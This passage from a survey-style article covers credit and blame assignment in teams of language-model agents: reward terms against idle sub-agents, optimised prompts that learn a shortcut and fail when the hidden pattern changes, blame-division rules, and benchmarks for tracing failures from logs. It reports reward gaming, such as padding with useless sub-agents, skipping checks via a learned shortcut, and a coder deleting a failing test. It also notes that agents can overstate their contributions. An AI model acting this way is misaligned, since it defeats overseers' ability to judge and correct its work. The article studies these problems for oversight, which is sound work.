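The main part, r_perf, rewards success at the task. The part called r_parallel rewards splitting the work up to save time, since an orchestrator that never creates sub-agents never finds out whether they help. But a simple bonus for parallel work also pays for sub-agents that do nothing useful, and the survey calls this pseudo-parallelism. Moonshot countered it with r_finish, which rewards the sub-agents for completing their work, and with a measure intended to tell real parallel progress from padding. (Completion alone would be weak protection, because a sub-agent with a trivial assignment completes it easily.)

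Moonshot also gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the final orchestrator got no reward for idle sub-agents. Without the bonus, however, the orchestrator may go back to doing everything alone. The company hasn't published the schedule or enough other detail for anyone to repeat the training, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the safeguards worked.

### A perfect score without the checks

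Developers can also optimise a team's instructions without changing the model's weights. Malenfant did this with the game in which an agent can give up part of its reward to uncover a hazard in its partner's case. An optimiser called GEPA showed the model batches of its own runs with their scores and had it propose better instructions. Malenfant repeated the process three times for each model.

Muse Spark's teams went from succeeding in 22.2% of games to succeeding in all of them, while the rate at which its agents queried fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had no need to query, because all three sets of instructions contained the rule to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next one down. That rule is always right in the main version of the game, and a model can work it out by reviewing many scored games.

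Agents could score much higher with this shortcut. Two agents that both query and choose correctly get 0.55 each, while two that follow the rule can also keep the local reward and get 1.00 each. Skipping the query isn't shirking here, because the team loses nothing by it as long as the pattern holds.

Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the pattern. In one version, the value of an option no longer indicated whether it was unsafe. In another, the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. Claude Opus 4.8 makes the comparison clearer, because one of its three optimised prompts led it to query every time and the other two led it to query almost never:

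| Optimised instructions | Query rate | Success with the original pattern | Success with no pattern | Success with the reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, all three prompts | 0.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, two prompts | Near 0% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An overseer who saw only the original results would have had no reason to prefer one of these prompts to another. Other models also differed in how often they queried. OLMo3.1-32B reached 91.1% success while querying almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B reached 77.1% without querying at all.

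With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of the changed games with no pattern and 100% of those with the pattern reversed. The changed games were therefore solvable, but these results are a poor baseline because an agent that simply takes the most valuable option is always right when the pattern is reversed. Muse's query rate with these instructions was also about 86% in the changed games, compared with 51.1% before. The agents can't see which pattern applies, so something else about the test conditions may have differed.

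### Rewarding a check only when it changes the result

Training agents to take a desired step doesn't always improve the team's result. When Malenfant fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-0.6B on scripted examples of querying and warning, its query rate rose from 0.4% to 74.5%, but its teams' success rate rose only to 0.7%, because the information rarely both reached the partner and led to a correct choice. The same training raised the success rate of SmolLM3-3B teams from 0.9% to 64.7%.

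Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, optimises instructions and rewards a query for its effect. It starts by making four copies of every two-agent case. The visible text is the same in all four, but the copies differ in whether each agent's unsafe option is its most valuable or second most valuable one. A rule based on the visible values can't solve all four, and Muse's shortcut solves just one.

CREDIT then replays each copy with and without an agent's query and compares the game's score:

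Value of the query = score with the query − best score without it

This is close to a difference reward, except that it removes one action instead of the whole agent. Suppose the partner always queries and both agents heed warnings. If the agent's query saves the partner from a wrong choice, it raises the two agents' average score from 0.20 to 0.55. If the partner would have chosen correctly anyway, the query lowers the average from 0.775 to 0.55. The agent earns credit only if it queries in all four copies and the query helps each time, so a lucky guess in one copy can't make up for a failure in another. The optimisation works first on querying, then on passing the warning along, then on using it, and finally on all three together.

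With CREDIT's instructions, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded in every game, whichever pattern applied. The smaller models improved but still lost information. OLMo-7B queried 99.0% of the time with the original pattern and succeeded in 42.2% of games, up from 2.9% with ordinary prompt optimisation. Gemma 4B queried about 92% of the time and succeeded in 26.0%.

These results cover five models with three sets of instructions each. CREDIT also requires knowing in advance which step the agents should take, and being able to change a hidden fact without changing anything the agents can see. For a reviewing agent, that would mean preparing programs that look equally sound until somebody runs them. This is possible for a test suite but much harder for ordinary work.

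Even with CREDIT, a query often made no difference to the result. Malenfant measured how often a query led to a better score than the best replay without it:

| Share of queries that improved the score | Original pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 40.9% | 33.3% | 7.3% |

Both models queried and passed on the information every time in all three versions. In the reversed version, the most valuable option is the right one, and an Opus agent would have taken it without a warning, so the query only reduced the team's score. Querying every time was still a sensible precaution, since the agents couldn't tell which version they were in. But an overseer who counted queries would have credited them with successes that the team would have had anyway.

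## How should blame for a joint failure be divided?

Blame attribution means dividing responsibility for a joint failure among the agents by a stated rule. Training can average credit over thousands of runs, but after one serious failure, an overseer wants to know which agent to fix. If several firms supplied the agents, a client also wants to know which firm should pay. Applying a rule to a single run requires knowing what each agent did, and finding the error in a trace is itself a hard problem.

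"Blame" also covers several questions that can have different answers. Suppose a reviewing agent approves a faulty program. Its approval helped cause the failure, because the program would not have gone out without it. The reviewer could have prevented the failure only if a check within its abilities would have found the fault. Whether the reviewer or its owner should answer for the failure depends on what the reviewer's instructions required and what it had reason to know.

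*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes a crash between two drivers. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash, while the other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided it by speeding. If blame depends only on consequences, the law-abiding driver gets more of it, but if it depends on duties, it falls on the driver who ignored the sign.

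Negligence law treats whether someone breached a duty and whether the breach caused harm as separate questions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) copies this structure in a system for auditing teams of agents. For each agent, the system reports which duties applied, whether the agent breached one, whether the breach changed the outcome, and how much harm the outcome did. For example, a reviewer that skipped a required test has breached a duty, but the breach didn't change the outcome if the faulty program would have passed that test anyway.

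Blame also depends on what an agent knew. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. The one with live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because Chockler and Halpern define blame as an agent's expected responsibility given what it knew. They add that what the agent ought to have known may matter more than what it did know. A coding agent that relied on a colleague's false notes could therefore deserve little blame for a failure even if it was fully responsible for it.

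### Two skipped checks

The rules for dividing responsibility produce different results even for a team of two. Suppose a coder and a reviewer each skip a check, and the run fails. Either check alone might have been enough to prevent the failure, or both might have been needed.

| Responsibility of coder and reviewer | Either check would have saved the run | Both checks were necessary |
|---|---|---|
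| But-for test | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Under the but-for test, which comes from law, an agent is to blame if the run would have succeeded but for that agent's omission. If either check was enough, both agents are fully to blame, and the total is 2. If both checks were necessary, neither the coder's check nor the reviewer's would have changed the result alone, so the total is 0, although together they could easily have prevented the failure. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) calls this a responsibility gap, in which a group is responsible but none of its members is, and uses "glut" for the opposite problem, holding too many agents responsible.

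Removing agents one at a time can fail to show which ones caused a failure, even when there are many agents. *MeClear* (2026) proves this for an agent's stored memories. If any one of several memories is enough to cause the same harm, deleting just one has no effect, so a test that deletes them one at a time finds them all harmless. The same reasoning would apply to five agents that all repeat the same false figure.

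The Shapley value avoids both problems by considering every group of agents. Write v(S) for the team's result if the agents in group S had acted correctly and the rest had acted as they did. With n agents, agent i's share is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that don't include i. It equals the average improvement from correcting agent i when the agents are corrected one at a time in a random order. The first agent corrected gets all the blame if either check was enough, and the last gets it all if both were necessary. Each agent comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so its share is 1/2 in both cases.

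Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed for the agent's own action to decide the outcome. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote decides it, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If either check was enough, each agent's omission already decides the outcome, so k is 0 and each agent's degree is 1. If both checks were necessary, an agent's omission would decide the outcome only if its colleague had made the other check, so k is 1 and each agent's degree is 1/2. The degrees needn't add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a fixed total.

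With three agents, the rules can also assign more blame to one agent than another. Suppose the failure would have been prevented by the researcher's check alone, or by the coder's and reviewer's checks together, but nobody checked anything. Under the but-for test, only the researcher is to blame. The degrees of responsibility are 1 for the researcher and 1/2 for each of the others, and the Shapley values are 2/3 for the researcher and 1/6 for each of the others.

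The Shapley value has a limitation too. It ignores whose error actually caused the failure, because v(S) depends only on who acted correctly. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A Shapley calculation based on who threw gives each of them 1/2. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for Suzy and 0 for Billy, provided the causal model includes which rock actually hit. The two measures differ in the same way for an agent whose bad instruction arrived after the damage was done.

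### Blame for average performance

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic study teams that make a sequence of decisions, and divide blame for a team's average performance rather than for a single failure. They start with the team's inefficiency, the gap between the best result it could achieve and the one it does achieve. They then calculate how much of that gap each group of agents could close if everyone else kept behaving the same way.

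The team of a researcher, a coder and a reviewer with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 passes 64.8% of its runs. If all three could be perfect, the inefficiency is 35.2 percentage points. Perfecting the coder alone would recover 16.2 points, and perfecting the researcher or the reviewer alone would recover 7.2. These gains add up to only 30.6 points because improving one agent raises the pass rate more when its colleagues are better. The Shapley value divides the full 35.2 points into about 18.1 for the coder and 8.6 for each colleague.

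Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the Shapley value with four other methods. Marginal contribution, like the but-for test, blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of other agents the same weight. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have put right. Average participation, their own method, splits each group's possible improvement equally among the members that contribute to it, then averages over all groups.

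| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the inefficiency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total blame equals the inefficiency | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| No group gets more blame than it could have put right | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agents that contribute equally get equal blame | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
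| An agent that makes no difference to any group gets none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame depends only on what the agent adds to each group, and never falls when that rises | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Improving the team's result never raises an agent's own blame | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |

The methods differ greatly when agents have to coordinate. If two agents skip their checks and both checks were needed to save the run, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no blame at all, average participation gives each agent 1/6, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2. The Banzhaf index can assign too much blame. If three agents skip their checks and any two checks would have saved the run, it gives each agent 1/2, which adds up to 1.5 for a single failure.

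No method could have a "yes" in every row. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a rule can't assign total blame exactly equal to the inefficiency, treat equal contributors equally, spare agents that make no difference, and also never raise an agent's blame for improving the team's result. Their proof uses a small game, which can be retold with a coder and a reviewer. Each can ignore a fault, patch over it or repair it. The result is worth 0 if both ignore the fault, and 2 if at least one repairs it and neither patches it. If either agent patches it, the fault is hidden and the result is worth 0.9 whatever the other does.

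If both agents ignore the fault, the inefficiency is 2. Either could have repaired the fault, so each gets a blame of 1. If the coder instead patches it, the result improves to 0.9 and the inefficiency falls to 1.1, but the reviewer can no longer reduce it. The reviewer's blame therefore drops to 0 and the coder takes the whole 1.1, so the coder gets more blame for improving the result than for ignoring the fault.

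Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that there is no single best method. Which property to give up depends on how the overseer will use the blame scores. The Shapley value is the natural choice if the scores must account for the whole loss, as when settling a claim between firms. Marginal contribution is better suited to encouraging each agent to improve, though it may assign no blame for failures that agents could have prevented only by acting together.

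### When the overseer has only estimates

These calculations assume that the overseer knows how each agent tends to behave, but in practice it has an estimate. If it knows only that the coder's reliability is between 0.75 and 0.85, the coder's marginal contribution to the inefficiency could be anywhere from 12 to 20 percentage points. An overseer that blames the coder for the middle of that range may be blaming it too much.

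Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a cautious standard: uncertainty must never raise an agent's blame above what full knowledge would justify. They call it Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. A rule can meet this standard by assigning each agent the least blame that fits the evidence, which here is 12 points.

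In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, with two agents on a grid and four on a graph, using a single best estimate typically blamed an agent too much, increasingly so as uncertainty grew. The cautious version of the Shapley value never blamed an agent too much, but it left more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grew. The cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame at all, even when the errors in the estimates were fairly small. Average participation stayed closest to the result it would have given with full knowledge, but it assigned less blame than the Shapley value. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that too little blame is also harmful because it weakens the incentive to behave well.

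### Ability and reaction

Most people would blame an agent less for a failure it could hardly have prevented. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) builds this intuition into the Shapley value. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Braking would have stopped one car 80% of the time and the other 40%. If both had braked, they would still have crashed 12% of the time, so only 0.88 of the responsibility is divided between them. The car more likely to stop gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24.

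The same calculation would work for two reviewers that both skipped a check, if one would have caught the fault twice as often as the other. But the overseer needs to know how often each would have caught it, so someone has to test the agents separately first.

Blame is harder to divide when agents react to one another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, imagine a bodyguard who puts an antidote into the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. A leading definition of causation, by Halpern and Pearl, counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control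 over the outcome. Their own definition takes into account whether each agent would still have faced the same situation when it acted. When they corrected for this and a related problem in simulated card games, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

### Uses on language-model teams

Researchers have begun to apply these rules, mostly the Shapley value, to teams of language models. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) had already used the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, and showed that it is the only rule with certain desirable properties. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to turn a team's score into a reward for each agent, which is negative for agents that lower the score. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction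 Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines the Shapley value with causal inference, on the grounds that language models asked to find the source of a failure in a trace often mistake symptoms for causes.

The obvious obstacle is the number of groups. Three agents form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024, and each group may need many runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* avoids reruns by using a language model to identify which agents' statements in a single recorded run support each part of the answer. In a medical question-answering team of three, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than trying every group, and the two methods' rankings largely agreed (rank correlation of 0.81).

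That method measures which agents contributed to the content of the answer, so it may be a poor guide to shirking. A reviewer that should have objected but stayed silent leaves no statement to trace. In more varied teams, however, the method identified agents that contributed little content but whose failure did a lot of damage.

Du and Chen account for silence by treating a required action that never happened as an event. Their system grades agents with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, then reruns the recorded events without each suspected cause to check that the outcome changes. On teams solving school mathematics problems, its error in attributing responsibility was about a third of a language-model judge's. In a benchmark based on robot accidents, it blamed nobody for genuine accidents, while the language-model judges always blamed someone. Exact reruns require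 fixed model weights and controlled randomness, so the check is only statistical for models accessed through a company's interface.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reruns single steps, sampling a new action from the same agent and measuring how the outcomes change, but its accuracy tests used synthetic failures with known causes. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which presents the C3 method for training teams, notes that reruns are exact only if the agents read nothing outside the recorded trace. Deciding what caused an outcome is also computationally hard in general, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to make it manageable.

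### Swapping agents without a log

An overseer that keeps no step-by-step record can still learn something by replacing an agent and comparing pass rates. Suppose it replaces the coder with one whose reliability, measured separately, is 0.95. In the running example, three teams with the same pass rate then come apart:

| Reliability of researcher, coder, reviewer | Pass rate before | Pass rate with the new coder |
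|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.770 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.684 |
| 0.648, 1, 1 | 0.648 | 0.616 |

If the new pass rate is 0.770, the old coder's reliability must have been 0.95 × 0.648/0.770, or about 0.8. Repeating this for the other agents would give all three reliabilities without reading any logs.

The number of runs depends on how certain the overseer wants to be. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the pass rates are p₁ and p₂, each version of the team needs this many runs:

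m = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting the difference between 0.648 and 0.770 takes about 215 runs with the old coder and 215 with the new one. (The estimates for training in the previous section used 4 instead of 7.85, which would detect the difference only about half the time.) If the coder was already right 90% of the time, as in the middle row, the improvement is 3.6 points and takes about 2,700 runs per version to detect. Swapping is therefore a practical way to find a clearly weak agent, but comparing good agents this way takes many more runs.

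The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If the new coder runs on the same model as the reviewer, the reviewer may miss the same faults that the coder makes, and the team will gain less than the formula predicts. The calculation also assumes that the partners don't adapt. If the reviewer's reliability slips from 0.9 to 0.85 because it grows less careful when the code is usually right, the pass rate rises only to 0.727. The overseer would then need about 540 runs per version and would underestimate how much better the new coder is.

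Swapping one agent at a time also misses the same cases as the but-for test. If a fault is caught only when both the coder and the reviewer check for it, and neither does, replacing just one of them won't change the result, so the overseer has to replace both at once to see a difference. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the old coder was less able, made less effort or deferred too readily to its colleagues.

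### Fair afterwards, useful beforehand

Blame can improve behaviour only if the agent or someone responsible for it responds to it. An agent with fixed weights won't check more carefully next week because a formula gave it two thirds of the blame for last week's failure. But its developer may use that share as a training penalty, or its owner may have to pay in proportion to it. The rule for dividing blame then affects future runs, and a rule that divides blame fairly after a failure may create the wrong incentives for preventing one.

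In the example of the two skipped checks, suppose the team loses 1 unit when a run fails, the overseer can see who checked, and each agent's penalty equals its responsibility under the chosen rule. Suppose also that each check takes effort worth 0.6 units if either one would save the run, and 0.4 units if both are necessary, so the team gains by preventing the failure in both situations. If neither agent is checking, the rule determines whether either has a reason to start.

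| | Either check saves the run, at a cost of 0.6 | Both checks are necessary, at a cost of 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Yes, it avoids a penalty of 1 | No, it has no penalty to avoid |
| Shapley value | No, it avoids a penalty of only 0.5 | Yes, it avoids a penalty of 0.5 |
| Degree of responsibility | Yes, it avoids a penalty of 1 | Yes, it avoids a penalty of 0.5 |

When either agent's check alone would have prevented the failure, the Shapley value gives each agent too little incentive to check, for the reason Holmstrom identified. The penalties add up to exactly the loss, so each agent bears only half of the damage that its own check would prevent. The but-for test gives the right incentive in this case because it charges each agent the full loss, but it charges neither agent when preventing the failure required both checks.

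The degree of responsibility does well in both columns, but its penalties add up to 2 for a loss of 1 when either check would have been enough. This is harmless for a training score, though two firms that owe real money would reasonably object to together paying twice the damage.

Agents could also learn to exploit the degree of responsibility. Suppose a coder deletes a failing test, and would have deleted it one step later if it had still been there. Two of the coder's actions would have to change for the test to survive. Under the version of the degree that Triantafyllou and colleagues examined in 2022, the coder's responsibility is therefore 1/2, while a coder that wouldn't have tried again gets 1, so persistence lowers responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of rules that doesn't count an agent's own would-be mistakes in its favour, so both coders get 1.

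Other researchers have the agents consider blame when they decide how to act. Mu and Najib show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their reward against the responsibility they would bear, such as cars that weigh a shorter journey against blame for a crash. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested language-model agents negotiate payments to one another based on estimates of their Shapley values. They negotiate partly because an agent often can't tell at the time what its contribution will eventually be worth. This lets an agent overstate its contribution, and the overseer can correct that only with evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

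## How accurately can a failure be traced from the logs?

The rules for dividing blame assume that the overseer knows what each agent did and what would have happened if it had acted differently. Failure attribution means using the trace of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted to fit. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

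In symbols, let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the failed run τ with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive error is then at step

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Suppose the researcher agent on the payment program misstates a currency rule in its notes at step 12, the coder follows the notes at step 31, and the reviewer approves the program at step 58 without running it. Correcting either the notes or the review would have made the run succeed, so the decisive error is the earlier one, at step 12.

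People also find it hard to trace a failure from the logs. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems into a benchmark called Who&When. One system was Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people had designed by hand, and the other 126 were teams that a program called CaptainAgent had each assembled for a single task. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or nearly half an hour per run. If an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, an expert had to visit the site to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the expert had to decide whose mistake had caused the run to fail. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They disagreed about some of these and settled them by discussion.

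### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. In the "all-at-once" method, the model receives the whole log and outputs an agent and a step as the source of the failure. In "step-by-step", it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In "binary search", it selects the half of the log that it labels as containing the mistake, then repeats this on the selected half until one step is left.

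| | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best two figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods. Each is an average over both kinds of team, with and without access to the task's correct answer. When GPT-4o was given the answer, the step-by-step method found the exact step in 25.5% of CaptainAgent's runs but only 7.0% of Magentic-One's. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

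Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent usually acts many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Mistakes also matter less when verdicts are combined over many runs. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused Magentic-One's failures. That is enough for an overseer deciding which agent to improve, but not for a client who wants a firm to pay for a particular failure.

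### Following an error through the log

One way to keep judges from mistaking symptoms for causes is to build a dependency graph, which records the earlier results that each step used.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to trace a failure in stages. The model first links steps that belong together by convention, such as a tool request and its result. It also links steps where an agent used earlier content, such as a figure copied into a calculation. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from, and notes whether later steps repeated or corrected it. Finally, it compares the suspicious steps by checking whether a correct alternative was available at each one and would have made the run succeed. DeFA splits long logs into segments and shows the model one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

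In one run, a team had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A browsing agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, an assistant agent compared the lists at step 16, and the team answered "five" at step 19, but the right answer was six. The retrieved ranking had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant had replaced it with the film ranked just below. Because the information was correct at step 12 and wrong at step 16, DeFA traced the error to step 16, as the human annotators had.

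Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, argue that a link between two steps doesn't show which of them went wrong. Their method also checks how the receiving agent used what it received, and labels each handoff as faithful use, a new error, an inherited error or a repair. On four sets of runs, using the links alone changed step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Adding the checks raised it by another 2.4 to 3.4 points, though the gain on the smallest set amounted to two runs out of 58.

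### Running the task again

An overseer that still has the failed system can rerun it from a suspect step and check whether a different action changes the outcome. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, using a model to propose suspect steps from the trace. On 220 failed runs, this raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%.

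Reruns give uncertain evidence because agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose a rerun from step 12 succeeds 30% of the time with the faulty notes and 80% of the time with corrected ones. By the formula used earlier for swapping agents, the overseer needs about twelve reruns of each version to detect the difference reliably. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by whether the suggested repair works, notes that a repair can work without fixing the earliest cause. Telling the reviewer to run the payment program would repair that run, even though the problem started with the researcher.

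Another approach repeats the whole task many times and compares the runs statistically. Deng and colleagues describe one such method, FAMAS, which estimates how suspicious an action is from how it varies across runs. Suppose a team attempts the same task twenty times and fails ten. If the reviewer approved the program without running it in nine of the failures but only two of the successes, that approval is a likely cause. It could still be a symptom, for example if the reviewer skips the check whenever the other agents have used up the token budget.

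*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares a failed run with successful runs on other tasks. It trains a model to reconstruct the steps of runs whose results passed verification. If the model reconstructs a step of the failed run poorly, that step is unusual, and a language model then examines it in context. Unusual steps can be harmless, so this method narrows the search but doesn't establish which step caused the failure.

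Developers can also train a model specifically to trace failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one such tracer, AgenTracer, which is the small model Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Its makers obtained the labels by rerunning failures with corrections and by planting errors. Given a new log, AgenTracer writes out its reasoning and names a step as the source of the failure, without rerunning anything. To train another tracer, *StepFinder* (2026) used a language model to write thousands of new failed runs, each with a different error. Human labels would be better grounded, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls them costly and often ambiguous.

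### Scores in 2026

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because the choice of model can matter as much as the method. Deng and colleagues ran eight methods on all 184 Who&When runs with the same models. These are some of the results with GLM-5.2, including ErrorProbe, which works backward from the visible symptoms and then tests its hypotheses:

| | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
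|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA had the best agent accuracy and exact-step accuracy with all three models tested. With one model, it beat the all-at-once method, which simply reads the whole log, by almost 35 points at finding the exact step but by only about 3 points at getting within three steps. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all-at-once did better than DeFA on the looser measure. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway gains much less from DeFA's elaborate method than the exact-step scores suggest.

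Even DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of the longest logs, which had 33 to 130 steps. Across all the logs, the labelled step was among its final candidates 83.2% of the time, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate rather than leaving out the right one.

Guo and colleagues tested eight methods with a single model, Jev, without giving it the correct answers to the tasks. BLADE found the exact step in 54.0% of CaptainAgent's runs and 31.0% of Magentic-One's, or 46.7% overall. This can't be compared directly with DeFA's score, which is six points higher, because the model and test setup also affect accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' tests, all-at-once found the exact step in 41.8% of the same 184 runs, more than twice its score with GLM-5.2. Part of this difference may be due to miscounting, since GLM-5.2 was often off by just one step, whereas Jev chooses from a list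 of numbered events.

For the same reason, the rise from 14.2% to 52.7% since 2025 doesn't cleanly measure progress in methods. Newer methods also don't always beat the original three on the same model. DeFA did in Deng and colleagues' tests, but in Guo and colleagues' tests, BLADE was the only one of five newer methods that found the exact step more often than all-at-once on average (57.6% against 52.0%, over five sets of runs). Guo and colleagues estimate that running BLADE on 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90 in total.

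### Errors that researchers planted

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The planted error serves as the label, so no expert has to judge the log. The label isn't certain, because a run could also fail through a new mistake made after the planted error. On 300 of these runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time.

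Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give reasons to distrust such high scores. They trained a simple classifier that judges each step by its words alone, without comparing it with other steps. On two of the benchmark's eight text-based systems, it picked the planted error in 100% and 95% of runs using only the agents' recorded reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% on the first of these systems, an agent that plays a text game. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the classifier detected mistakes that were plain in the text or traces of how the researchers planted them. Either way, a judge could score well without comparing steps.

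The text-game runs also contain a more obvious clue to the planted error. Planting it stopped the system from recording the agent's later reasoning, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of the two untrained judges they tested fell by at most 9. Tracers trained on planted errors may therefore learn to detect signs of the planting rather than the error itself, although this evidence comes from one system. Guo and colleagues found a different clue in the benchmark's Magentic-One runs, where comparing the messages with a progress ledger exposed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs. They removed the ledger before testing any method.

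Natural failures look different. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds, a word classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both found 50.3% overall, so an overseer who saw only the total would think them equally useful. (All the coding failures were planted, so the subject matter may explain some of the gap.)

The scoring rule can also mislead. In Aegis, a third benchmark, a judge must name the set of agents at fault and gets partial credit for a partly correct answer. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only an exactly correct set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. An overseer who rewarded a judge by the lenient score would therefore encourage it to blame agents that were not at fault.

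### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that, because of this, developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When. For example, a coding agent that used the wrong currency rule may have misread its notes or never received them, and its output can look the same in both cases.

To measure the effect, they recorded failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a single-agent coding system. The traces included each agent's full input as well as metadata, such as the agents' instructions and the system's design. A model then searched the trace for the error, with parts of it removed in some conditions:

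| Trace available to the model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

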